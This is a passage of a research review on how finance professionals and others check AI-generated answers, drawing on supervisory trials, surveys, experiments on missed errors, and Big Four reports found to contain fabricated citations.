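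The submitted answers don't show how many people verified the tool's output. Someone could have confirmed an answer in the SFCR and submitted it unchanged, or added a sentence from general knowledge without opening the report.

Many participants said they checked the tool's answers against their own reading of the document, and some were not sure whether to trust them. The researchers suggest showing users how confident the model is, which would help only if the model were less confident when it was wrong. About 100 participants also attended a workshop where the researchers presented early results and asked for feedback.

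The researchers did not log who opened the source or ask some people to check and others not to. The gain of 0.32 points is therefore the combined effect of the tool and whatever checking people chose to do. Without checking, the gain might have been smaller, but the trial can't show by how much.

### Did curiosity hide part of the time saving?

Fitzpatrick and colleagues think AI could save more time than the 17 minutes they measured. Many participants were curious about the tool, so they tried different questions and checked its answers instead of finishing as fast as they could.

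This is plausible for the time people spent experimenting, which should fall as they get used to a tool. The 60-minute limit may also have made the time saved look smaller. People without AI took 50 minutes on average, so the limit probably cut some of them short.

Staff would still need to spend time checking answers in their daily work. They might check more than they did in the trial, because mistakes in real supervision have consequences. If they skipped the checks to save time, they might lose some of the gain in quality.

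All the times were self-reported, and nobody enforced the limit. On average, the tool saved about 1.4 minutes per question. If proper verification added more than that to the time people already spent checking, the saving would disappear.

### A later trial at the Federal Reserve

In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) at the US Federal Reserve Board compared different ways of using an AI tool. They asked three of the Board's financial analysts to answer 30 questions about each of several large European banks. The questions came from an earlier Federal Reserve project on what banks were doing about climate change, and that project's carefully reviewed answers served as the answer key.

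For each bank, a computer split the questions about evenly between two methods. The analysts answered one half by searching the bank's documents themselves and the other half by asking a RAG tool running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, whose first answer they had to accept. At least two weeks later, they went through the questions assigned to the tool again, and this time they could ask it follow-up questions, open the documents or do neither.

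| | No AI | First AI answer only | Free to follow up or open the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the key | 52.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| Easy questions | 66.7% | 76.3% | 90.0% |
| Medium questions | 61.3% | 69.9% | 73.0% |
| Hard questions | 34.5% | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| Average minutes per question | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The reported average of 0.3 minutes for first answers must be wrong, because the researchers recorded anything under a minute as half a minute. The three analysts' individual averages were between 0.5 and 0.7 minutes. With those times, AI is still much faster, but by about 85% rather than the 90% the paper reports.

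The analysts did better when they were free to follow up or check than when they worked without AI, and the difference is statistically significant. They also improved on the tool's first answers by seven percentage points, but with about 170 answers on each side, that gap could easily be due to chance. The analysts were also seeing the questions for a second time, which may have helped them.

Botti and colleagues found that the analysts opened the source for 24% of the easy questions, 38% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The researchers see this as some evidence that the analysts could tell when a check was needed.

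But the analysts checked answers to hard questions barely more often than answers to medium ones, even though the tool was wrong far more often on the hard ones. When they had to accept its first answer, 30% of their answers to medium questions and 67% of their answers to hard questions did not match the answer key. They seem to have known which questions were easy, but not which of the others the tool was most likely to get wrong.

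Answers were not significantly more accurate when the analysts had opened the source. The analysts probably opened it when they already doubted the answer, so this result doesn't show that checking was useless. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to decide at random which answers people check.

The results also differed greatly between the three analysts. The one who knew the most about AI tools matched the key on 33% of questions without AI and 75% when free to follow up. The one who knew the most about banking fell from 73% to 67%. With only three people, these are anecdotes, but the Irish trial also found smaller gains among staff who did well without help.

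Even with the best method, about a third of the answers differed from the key. The team that wrote the key had spent much longer on each question, with several rounds of review and some group discussion. The researchers estimate that AI could cut the work for all 29 banks in the original project from 290 hours to 87, but both figures cover only a first attempt, without that review.

### Other tests by financial authorities

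The National Bank of Slovakia also ran a randomised trial, but its tasks were general office work rather than questions about regulated reports. *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI* (Marsal and Perkowski, 2025) found large improvements in quality and speed for most participants. Less skilled staff gained most in quality, as in Ireland, while more skilled staff gained mainly in speed. AI was less useful for routine tasks.

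*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports another trial, of software that helps supervisors find companies exaggerating their use of AI and sets out the evidence for each claim. Among 14 analysts from two provincial securities bureaus, those with the software detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43.1% faster. False alarms did not differ significantly.

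These effects are large for such a small group. According to the paper, 92.9% of the analysts who had the software found its reports useful. That figure is puzzling because it equals 13 out of 14, and some of the 14 analysts were supposed to be working without the software.

In an older test at the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, Meta's 2023 model Llama2-70B summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Assessors who did not know which summaries were AI-generated gave the human ones 81% and the AI ones 47%, the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz reports.

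The model worked alone, so the test doesn't show how staff would have done with its help. But the assessors generally agreed that using its summaries could create more work, partly because someone would have to check the facts (Riotact, 2024). This was their opinion, not a measurement of time.

Supervisors have started using AI much faster than researchers have tested it with supervisory staff. In Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), only about a quarter of the 35 authorities said they did not use it. The most common use was summarising.

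Some authorities do test their tools first. *Supervisory screening with large language models* (2026) presents a procedure that compares bank prospectuses with capital rules and ranks possible discrepancies for a supervisor to consider. Its developers tested it on anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, and it found discrepancies that had later mattered in legal disputes.

Lagonsin (2026), in *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight*, reports that several UK regulators compare a tool's answers with reference answers and require a minimum score. These tests measure how often the tool's drafts are wrong on the regulators' own kind of question, but not what share of those errors staff would catch. They also take time to prepare, because someone has to write the correct answers in advance.

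## When do people check an AI answer, and when do they not?

The tests by financial authorities do not show what staff do after they get an AI answer. In surveys, people say they check when an answer matters, when they know little about the subject, or when something looks odd. When researchers observe users, most check something, but often not the part that is wrong. This evidence comes mainly from the general public, students and programmers. The few experiments with auditors and finance executives measured how much participants used AI output, not whether they compared it with a source.

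### Doubting, checking and using an answer

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle AI answers that may be wrong. It focuses mainly on tools that an organisation offers under its own name, such as a customer service chatbot or an internal knowledge tool. The review separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) from verification and reliance. It also distinguishes trying to verify an answer from succeeding, since someone can open the source and still miss the error.

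A person can doubt, check or reject an AI answer without doing the other two. An accountant may doubt a figure and use it anyway because the filing is due that evening. Another may check an answer without doubting it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes a respondent whose employer's AI policy requires every response to be checked. A person can also reject a correct answer without checking it, simply because it came from AI.

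In experiments, people readily rely on AI answers without checking them. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed members of South Korean workplace pension plans to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each person then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, either aggressive or conservative, and could revise their choice. About 81% revised it, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen, on average about half of the way.

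Participants were randomly assigned to see one of two recommendations, so the advice itself must have caused the difference between the groups. The groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. The participants were ordinary savers making a hypothetical choice with no single right answer, so the result shows how strongly AI advice can influence people, but not that they were wrong to follow it.

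Most studies can't distinguish between participants who accepted a wrong AI answer because they never doubted it, those who doubted it but didn't check, and those who checked but missed the error. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. A reporting team would need to know which of these happened, because a reminder to be careful might help someone who never doubted the answer but would do little for someone who had checked the wrong table.

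User satisfaction isn't a reliable measure of accuracy either. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing a car in which people found AI search more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

### What users say

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, run between December 2024 and January 2025 with mostly open questions. The researchers recruited respondents through their university, LinkedIn and email. Nearly all lived in Germany or Switzerland, about a quarter were students, and most had jobs.

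Of the 187 respondents who used AI tools, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. One respondent was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when their own knowledge couldn't settle the matter, and when the answer seemed illogical. These three reasons recur throughout the survey. A quarter of respondents decided according to the consequences of an error. For instance, they would check something for an essay or for work, but not a piece of general knowledge. Several relied on gut feeling.

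Some respondents said they always verified AI output, but elsewhere in the survey admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically. They may not have thought that summaries need verifying. For financial reports this would be a serious gap, because summarising is the most common use of AI among supervisors, and a reader who looks only at the summary can't see what it has left out.

Kelley and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States similar questions in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always". Another 24% checked rarely or never. A common reason for checking was work, where people were responsible for the result or didn't want to send a client something wrong. People who didn't check said that their tasks were unimportant, that they trusted the tool, or that checking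 defeated the purpose of using it. Three of the five authors work for Google, which sells such tools.

The gap between 38% and 13% for "always" is probably due largely to differences in the samples and the wording. In the American survey, people answered in their own words, and 28% just said yes, which could mean they check every answer or only a few. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. That 66% could include people who check most answers but once used one without checking it. Unlike the small Irish survey, none of these surveys asked about regulated reports.

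*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) reports on a RAG tool at a technology company with more than 300,000 employees. The tool answered questions about pay, leave and other personnel matters, with links to the source articles. Of the 25 employees who filled in a questionnaire, 13 (52%) said they never or rarely clicked the links. This is the best-known figure for a workplace tool, but even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere between about a third and 70%.

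Some employees who didn't click still checked the answer by comparing it with the company's older search system or asking a manager. Others thought the answer was enough for a simple question. Nineteen of the 25 said they would rephrase their question if the answer was poor, but people only do that once they have noticed that something is missing.

### Checks that miss the error

People can behave quite differently from how they say they do. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people with at least basic programming skills work with an AI coding agent, a tool that writes and edits code by itself. Each person had six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made an automatic test fail in two, and had a silent error that the test didn't catch in two. The researchers had told participants that passing the test did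 not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

In one task, which resembles bookkeeping, the code had to add up a member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero.

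The researchers followed what happened in the 71 silent-error tasks for which they had results:

| What the participant did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

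Participants fixed two more errors in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. So people made an extra check in more than nine out of ten tasks but still left most of the errors in the work they handed over. The largest drop was between the first and second rows, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases they had the evidence on the screen but didn't recognize what it meant.

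In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants failed to fix the error, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. Time spent on the task was a better indicator of whether they had caught the error, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. In the next three, the share of silent errors participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They still made an extra check on about 91% of tasks, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Some of the gain may have come from practice rather than the feedback.

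These were short exercises with planted errors, and some participants said the stakes felt low. A finance manager who has to sign a filing might take more care. But a third of the tasks contained a silent error, far more than the 1% to 2% of claims that were contradicted in the investment memos. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may have less reason to look for one.

### Why people stop checking

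Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users (eight students and four working professionals) about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. Time pressure came up often. One interviewee put less thought into the work when rushing and accepted lower quality to get it finished. Another admitted that, when really busy, they might not notice they had stopped paying attention. Finance teams with a filing deadline face the same pressure. But the interviewees were relying on memory, and the researchers did not give some people less time than others, so the interviews can't show how much a deadline reduces checking.

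Interviewees also deliberately checked answers less closely when little was at stake or when the tool had done well before, and several saw this as a sensible way to save effort. That can be reasonable, but it becomes over-reliance when the user misjudges how often the tool is wrong or how much an error would matter.

People may trust an AI tool more when their employer supplies it. One employee interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that people "innately trust things internally" and were trusting AI too much. Yet a product owner at the same company told users that the risk of using AI was theirs. A company might approve a tool because it keeps data confidential, which has no bearing on whether a particular answer is right. This evidence comes from a few interviews, and Blanchard and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied how a company's branding affects trust.

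Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which people found well-structured, fluent answers more trustworthy, whether or not they were accurate. People also trusted answers with references, even when the references were invented or irrelevant, but their trust typically fell once they looked the references up.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing the evidence oneself. It can affect people who have already reached their own answer. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when these matched their own initial mistakes. They seem to have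 treated the agreement as confirmation.

### When errors become rare

People who seldom see a tool fail tend to stop checking its output. One of the 12 interviewees used to check the AI's work but stopped after deciding it was good. A respondent in the American survey described the same change after long use.

In the programming experiment, a single success after a visible failure may have been enough to restore participants' trust. When a silent error came straight after a task in which the automatic test had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Across all silent errors,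 participants did equally well before and after a visible failure.

Experience with an accurate tool is a weak guide to its error rate. If a tool gets 1% of answers wrong, independently of each other, the chance that 50 answers contain no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so most users would see no errors in 50 answers even if they checked every one. Users who don't check will also count undetected errors as successes, so they can come to trust the tool more even if its accuracy hasn't improved.

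A more accurate tool can still improve the finished work, even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a team replaces a tool that gets 10% of answers wrong with one that gets 2% wrong, and its catch rate falls from 50% to 9%, as in the experiment. Uncaught errors would drop from 5% of answers to about 1.8%, but the team would have little protection against the occasional serious mistake. The 10% and 2% error rates are hypothetical, and it is unknown whether finance reviewers' catch rates fall this steeply. Finding out would take an experiment that gives similar reviewers the same kind of report with different numbers of errors.

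### Why "I check when it looks wrong" fails

In the American survey, 11% of those who described their habits said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew. This takes little time and catches glaring errors, but Kelley and colleagues warn that it may lead people to skip verification when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot.

The share of answers with an escaped error depends on three things:

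escaped errors = *e* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

Here *e* is the draft error rate, *s* is the share of wrong answers that look wrong enough to trigger a check, and *c* is the share of errors that a check finds. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and ten of those look wrong enough to check, *e* is 5% and *s* is 20%. Even if every check is perfect (*c* = 1), the other 40 errors go undetected because nobody checks those answers.

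Some correct answers will also look odd. If 38 of the 950 do, the user checks 48 answers and accepts the other 952 without checking them. Of those 952, 4.2% are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, so an answer that looks fine is only slightly more likely to be right than the average answer.

The habit can even lead people to trust a wrong answer over a correct one. In the solvency example, an analyst who remembers last year's ratio of 150% will find the stale answer of 150% reassuring and may be suspicious of the correct 140%. The pathologists likewise trusted answers that matched their existing mistakes.

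A rule based on the type of answer avoids some of this trouble because it doesn't depend on how the answer looks. A team might check every ratio that goes into a summary, or every explanation of a change. Blanchard and colleagues found some promising evidence that people detect more errors when they know where a particular AI system tends to fail. But none of the studies they reviewed varied the type of content, so it's still unclear whether people naturally check numbers more closely than other text.

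### Accountants, auditors and finance executives

ICAS (2026), the professional body for chartered accountants in Scotland, commissioned a year-long study at one medium-sized UK accounting firm, with 50 interviews and a survey of more than 200 staff. In the survey, 72% worried that generative AI could produce errors or wrong decisions. The published findings don't include how often staff opened a source, so they don't show whether this worry led to more checking. While 74% said AI speeds up their tasks, only 22% reported a substantial increase in their overall work rate. Time spent checking could explain part of that difference, but so could many other things.

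Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied how generative AI affects the quality and efficiency of financial reporting, using a survey of 277 accountants and task data from 79 small and medium-sized firms that use AI accounting software, mostly for routine bookkeeping. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, an article from Stanford's business school, reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain.

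Junior accountants may also use the AI's suggestions too little, which likewise reduces their gains, according to the researchers quoted in CFO Dive. These patterns come from field data, and firms did not assign accountants to tasks at random, so the groups may differ in more than experience.

The senior accountants' habit is useful, but it depends on the software reporting low confidence, so an error made with high confidence would not prompt anyone to step in. Senior staff also seem to protect themselves by choosing where to use AI. According to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog that quotes the paper, more experienced accountants used AI slightly more for categorising transactions and slightly less for accruals, which require more judgement. In a small pilot experiment, people randomly assigned AI help categorised accounts faster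 and more accurately than those without it, so using the tool's output can be the right choice.

Finance executives may prefer an AI's estimate to a person's. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes an experiment, published in 2024, with 115 financial executives, 62% of whom were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. They had to decide the value of a fictitious company's patent after seeing an auditor's estimate. The researchers varied whether the company used human specialists or AI for its own valuations, and whether the auditor's estimate came from a person or AI.

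In an experiment on valuing a patent, executives whose company used AI ended up nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from AI than when it came from a person, a difference of about $1.05 million in the patent's value. Executives whose company used human specialists rated the AI's estimate about as reasonable as the human one. A patent has no single correct value, so the experiment can't show whether moving closer was a mistake. It suggests that a company's own use of AI makes its managers more willing to act on AI figures from elsewhere.

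Auditors can be too reluctant to rely on AI. In two experiments, described in their 2026 article for the Illinois CPA Society, Peecher, Stirnkorb and colleagues gave experienced auditors in the Netherlands an audit case with advice from a specialist. The specialist always reached the same conclusion, and only how much the specialist had relied on AI varied. Just before the case, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill and others about their strongest.

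*Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) reports that auditors who had written about a weakness gave less weight to good advice that relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist less competent. Those who had written about a strength didn't discount the advice. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their journey to work. Auditors who had written about a strength gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

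The discounting had little to do with the evidence, since the conclusion was identical each time. But the advice was always good, so any increase in reliance counted as an improvement. These experiments wouldn't have shown whether the same exercise also made auditors accept bad advice more readily. The advice also came through a human specialist, and auditors may react differently when they read a chatbot's answer directly.

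### What expertise protects against

Knowledge of the subject helps people catch errors. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but if the pattern holds for finance, an actuary who rarely uses AI would review an SFCR draft better than a frequent AI user who knows little about solvency rules. Beginners were no less confident than the others, so they couldn't rely on their confidence to judge when to ask for help.

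Even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the errors. Experts do best when an error conflicts with something they know, but they can miss one that agrees with what they already believe, as the pathologists did. In the Federal Reserve trial, knowledge of banking didn't guarantee better results with AI either.

Experts also need something to check against. Hugie and colleagues observed ten biologists who used an AI agent to analyse their own tissue data. All ten inspected images to judge its work, and four opened the data in an outside viewer they already knew, because the agent's static pictures didn't show what they needed. One of them got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. The study didn't measure how many errors the biologists missed. An actuary tracing a figure in an AI draft back to a capital model's output may also have to leave the AI tool and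 lose time.

If checking takes too much effort, professionals may ignore the AI altogether. Hugie and colleagues cite research by Lebovitz and colleagues on radiologists in three hospital departments. In one department, radiologists investigated the AI's recommendations, compared them with their own reading of the images and used them in their judgements. In the other two, radiologists did none of this, and the AI had no part in their final decisions. Ignoring the AI prevents over-reliance, but any good advice it gives is lost.

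### Do people check as much as they say?

After each task, the programmers rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and the researchers compared these ratings with logs of the programmers' activity. Programmers generally spent longer and ran the code more often on tasks where they rated their checking higher than they usually did, though both links were weak. Sixteen programmers caught one silent error and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost one point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the error.

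Comparisons between people were much less informative. Participants who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check measurably more than those who gave themselves low ones. So a manager who asks team members how carefully they check AI answers may learn little about who is most careful. Asking the same person after each piece of work could reveal more, at least if they have no reason to exaggerate.

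There is little evidence comparing what office staff say about checking AI answers with what they do. Ali and colleagues had both search logs and a questionnaire, but the logs covered Egypt, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Pakistan, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, while the questionnaire went to employees in Germany, the United States, India, Austria, Switzerland and France, so they couldn't compare what people said with what they clicked. In finance, the closest available study to one that recorded checking is the Federal Reserve trial, which had three analysts.

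Activity logs can also be a misleading measure of checking. In the programming experiment, the people who fixed a silent error spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with about 43% for those who missed it, probably because they were reading the code and thinking about the requirements. A system that counts clicks and keystrokes would have recorded some of the best reviewers as inactive. It would also record a proper check when an analyst opened the SFCR at the right page but read the ratio from last year's column.

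## How often do AI errors get past review in finance and accounting firms?

There seems to be no measured rate of AI errors getting past review at any finance or accounting firm. Researchers can plant errors in a task and count how many the participants miss, but a firm can't do this with its own work because nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained. The available evidence consists of surveys, mostly from companies that sell reporting or checking software, and a few published reports in which outsiders found the errors.

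### Two surveys from 2026

Workiva, which sells software for preparing financial reports, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them top executives. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (August 2026), 26% of the executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. Yet 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report without human review, and 45% were "very" confident, according to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate, but 26% also say errors*. Among practitioners, 76% were at least somewhat confident.

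Workiva's announcement paraphrases the survey questions instead of quoting them, and news outlets have reported the 26% in incompatible ways. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports, as Workiva does, that the errors had reached investors, other outsiders or boards. But Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, writes that auditors caught the mistakes before they got that far, which would make the 26% a sign that review was working. Workiva's own version is safer to use.

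Workiva sees a disconnect between the 84% and the 26%. The two figures add up to 110%, so between 10% and 26% of the executives must be in both groups. An executive who knows of one error among thousands of AI outputs might still be somewhat confident in the next one, but putting that output in an annual report without review is harder to defend.

The wording of a question about trust can also greatly change the answer. In a Wakefield Research survey described in CFO Dive's *‘Massive trust gap’ hinders CFOs’ AI ambitions, study finds* (2026), only 14% of chief financial officers "completely" trusted AI to deliver accurate accounting data on its own, and 97% called human oversight critical.

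Macabacus, which sells software for building and checking financial models and presentations, published the second survey in September. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The other 38% were confident that none had. The respondents use the company's software and work in fields such as investment banking, private equity and corporate finance. Macabacus says it surveyed its 75,000 users, but its announcement doesn't give the number who replied.

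The headlines overstate what the survey question measured. The question also covered errors that reached internal decision-makers, but the full title of Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a* (2026) mentions only a "client". Randall's headline presents individuals' beliefs as a fact about most firms.

### What these surveys can and cannot show

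Of the 62% of respondents who believed an error had got past review, 46% (about 29% of all respondents) chose "probably, but no one noticed". They were reporting a suspicion, since they said no one had seen the error. They may well be right, given how many errors people miss in experiments. The 38% who were sure that no error had got past review were in no better position to know.

Even if every respondent were right, the 62% would not be the share of documents with errors, because a low error rate per document adds up over many documents. A 62% chance of at least one error means that about 0.5% of documents are affected for someone who sends out 200 a year, and 4.7% for someone who sends out 20. The survey result fits both rates, and a manager deciding how much to check would want to know which is closer.

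Workiva's question is better in one respect, because Workiva asked about errors that an internal audit detected. But a company that never audits its use of AI has no detected errors to report, so the 26% could be too low. It could also overstate the problem, since it includes errors of any size and counts those that reached boards together with those that reached outside readers. If a director notices a wrong figure in a draft SFCR and sends it back, the error has escaped the staff's review, but the public never sees it. Answers also varied by country, with 21% of executives in Australia reporting such errors (Mitchell, 2026, *Australian executives trust AI despite audit error findings*).

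Both sponsors sell products meant to solve the problem they describe, which gives them a reason to choose questions and headlines that make it look large, though the answers may still be accurate. Accounting Today lists several other surveys with similar results, but those also come from companies with something to sell, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Some of these surveys also measure different things. Schellman, a compliance firm, found that 65% of respondents had experienced AI-related incidents or near misses in the previous 24 months. A near miss may be an error that someone caught in time. Parseur, which sells data extraction software, found that 69% of the business leaders who were confident in their data at least sometimes found errors in data taken from documents. Those errors may not have come from generative AI.

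Respondents are more reliable on matters they can observe, such as their firm's procedures. In the Macabacus survey, 36% of those who used AI daily or weekly worked at firms with no approved tools, accuracy checks or structured review. Only 23% of firms had all three.

The same survey found that 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors. Randall thinks this gap makes errors more likely to go unnoticed. It could equally be reassuring, because senior people review the work and scepticism makes them more useful reviewers.

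Estimating how often errors get past review would require checking every AI-assisted statement in a random sample of finished documents against the underlying records, which none of these surveys did.

### Four firms, four sets of faulty reports

The documented failures come from the Big Four, the world's largest accounting and consulting networks. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders exposed apparent AI errors in publications by all four. Deloitte's publication was a paid report for a government, and the others were studies published to promote the firms' expertise. None of these publications were audited accounts or regulatory filings.

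In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report it had commissioned from Deloitte. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found it "full of fabricated references" and alerted the media. The report attributed a made-up quote to a federal court judge and cited non-existent reports by experts in law and software engineering. According to the department, Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect. A revised version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models.

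Deloitte removed 14 of the 141 references and refunded part of its fee, according to the South Korean legal column *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* (정, 2026). The department published the report without noticing the errors, which a reviewer could have caught by looking up the references and reading the judgment. Checking all 141 references would take a while, but a random sample of 20 would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 14.

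In late 2025, EY Canada published a 44-page study of fraud in customer loyalty schemes, naming two partners and a senior manager as authors. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, examined the study in May 2026. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that 16 of the study's 27 references were hallucinated and that EY removed it from its website. National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* puts the share at over 70%, but that figure includes broken links and incorrect references.

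A reviewer who opened three of the 27 references at random would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one of the 16. The reviewer could also have found a problem without leaving the document. As GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* points out, the summary values all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and says 30% to 50% of them go unused. Page 10 values the unused points alone at $200 billion, which would make the total at least $400 billion. The source cited for the second figure is a McKinsey report that doesn't exist. The same citation had appeared in a blog post six months earlier, so the EY authors or their tool may have copied it from there.

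In October 2025, KPMG International published a study of how companies use AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026, UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all said the study's claims about them were wrong, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026). KPMG withdrew the study and began an investigation. A spokesperson said the firm expects its people to follow its AI guidelines, which include having a person validate content and verify sources.

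The KPMG instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the study's 45 citations were accurate. This doesn't mean that the other 40 sources were invented. In 28 cases a real source existed but the citation garbled its title, author or date, and 12 citations were too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged whether each source it could identify backed up the claim attached to it. Combining its two lists gives this breakdown:

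| | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate citation (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled citation (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 11 of the garbled ones did. A reviewer who only checked that the sources existed would therefore have passed some unsupported claims and rejected some supported ones. The errors were plain to anyone who read the sources. One claim about a railway's AI agents rested on a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. In a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were people. The study team could also have asked the companies whether the descriptions were right.

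In July 2026 GPTZero flagged four reports that PwC Middle East had published since 2024, and the Financial Times verified the errors. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) describes fake footnotes, misattributed claims and made-up sources. One report cited a PwC survey of chief executives, but the footnote led to a news article that did not mention the survey. PwC could have caught this error by clicking on the link or asking its own survey team.

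Another footnote's web address contained the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which suggests that someone had followed a link from ChatGPT. This is good evidence that an author used AI for research, but not that AI wrote the report. One of the four reports also claimed that governments in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia rely on a PwC product. In *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*, The Decoder found no evidence for this claim. It also questioned whether AI is the problem, since firms exaggerated in their marketing long before they had chatbots.

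GPTZero gains customers from these stories, and its investigation of EY ends with an invitation to try its checking tool. Its findings about citations are still fairly strong because anyone can open a link or search for a title. Testimony from the organisations KPMG described also supports the findings in that case. GPTZero's estimates of how much of the text AI wrote deserve less weight because outsiders can't check them in the same way. In KPMG's case, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) still lists the system used and the extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed.

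These cases show that review can fail at large firms, even with partners' names on the work and, at KPMG at least, a policy that required checking. We can't tell from them how often it fails, because GPTZero automatically searches consulting firms' public reports and publishes the bad ones, and in its account of the EY case it didn't say how many it scanned. The errors at these four firms may be rare among thousands of publications, or there may be more in reports that nobody has examined closely.

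### No confirmed case in a regulated filing

As of early December 2026, no AI error appears to have been publicly confirmed in a securities filing, an SFCR, an audit file, an actuarial report or a supervisory return. But in April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge after its restructuring team submitted a court document with several AI hallucinations, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. Lawyers answer to the court for what they submit, so a formal duty doesn't guarantee that someone has checked every citation.

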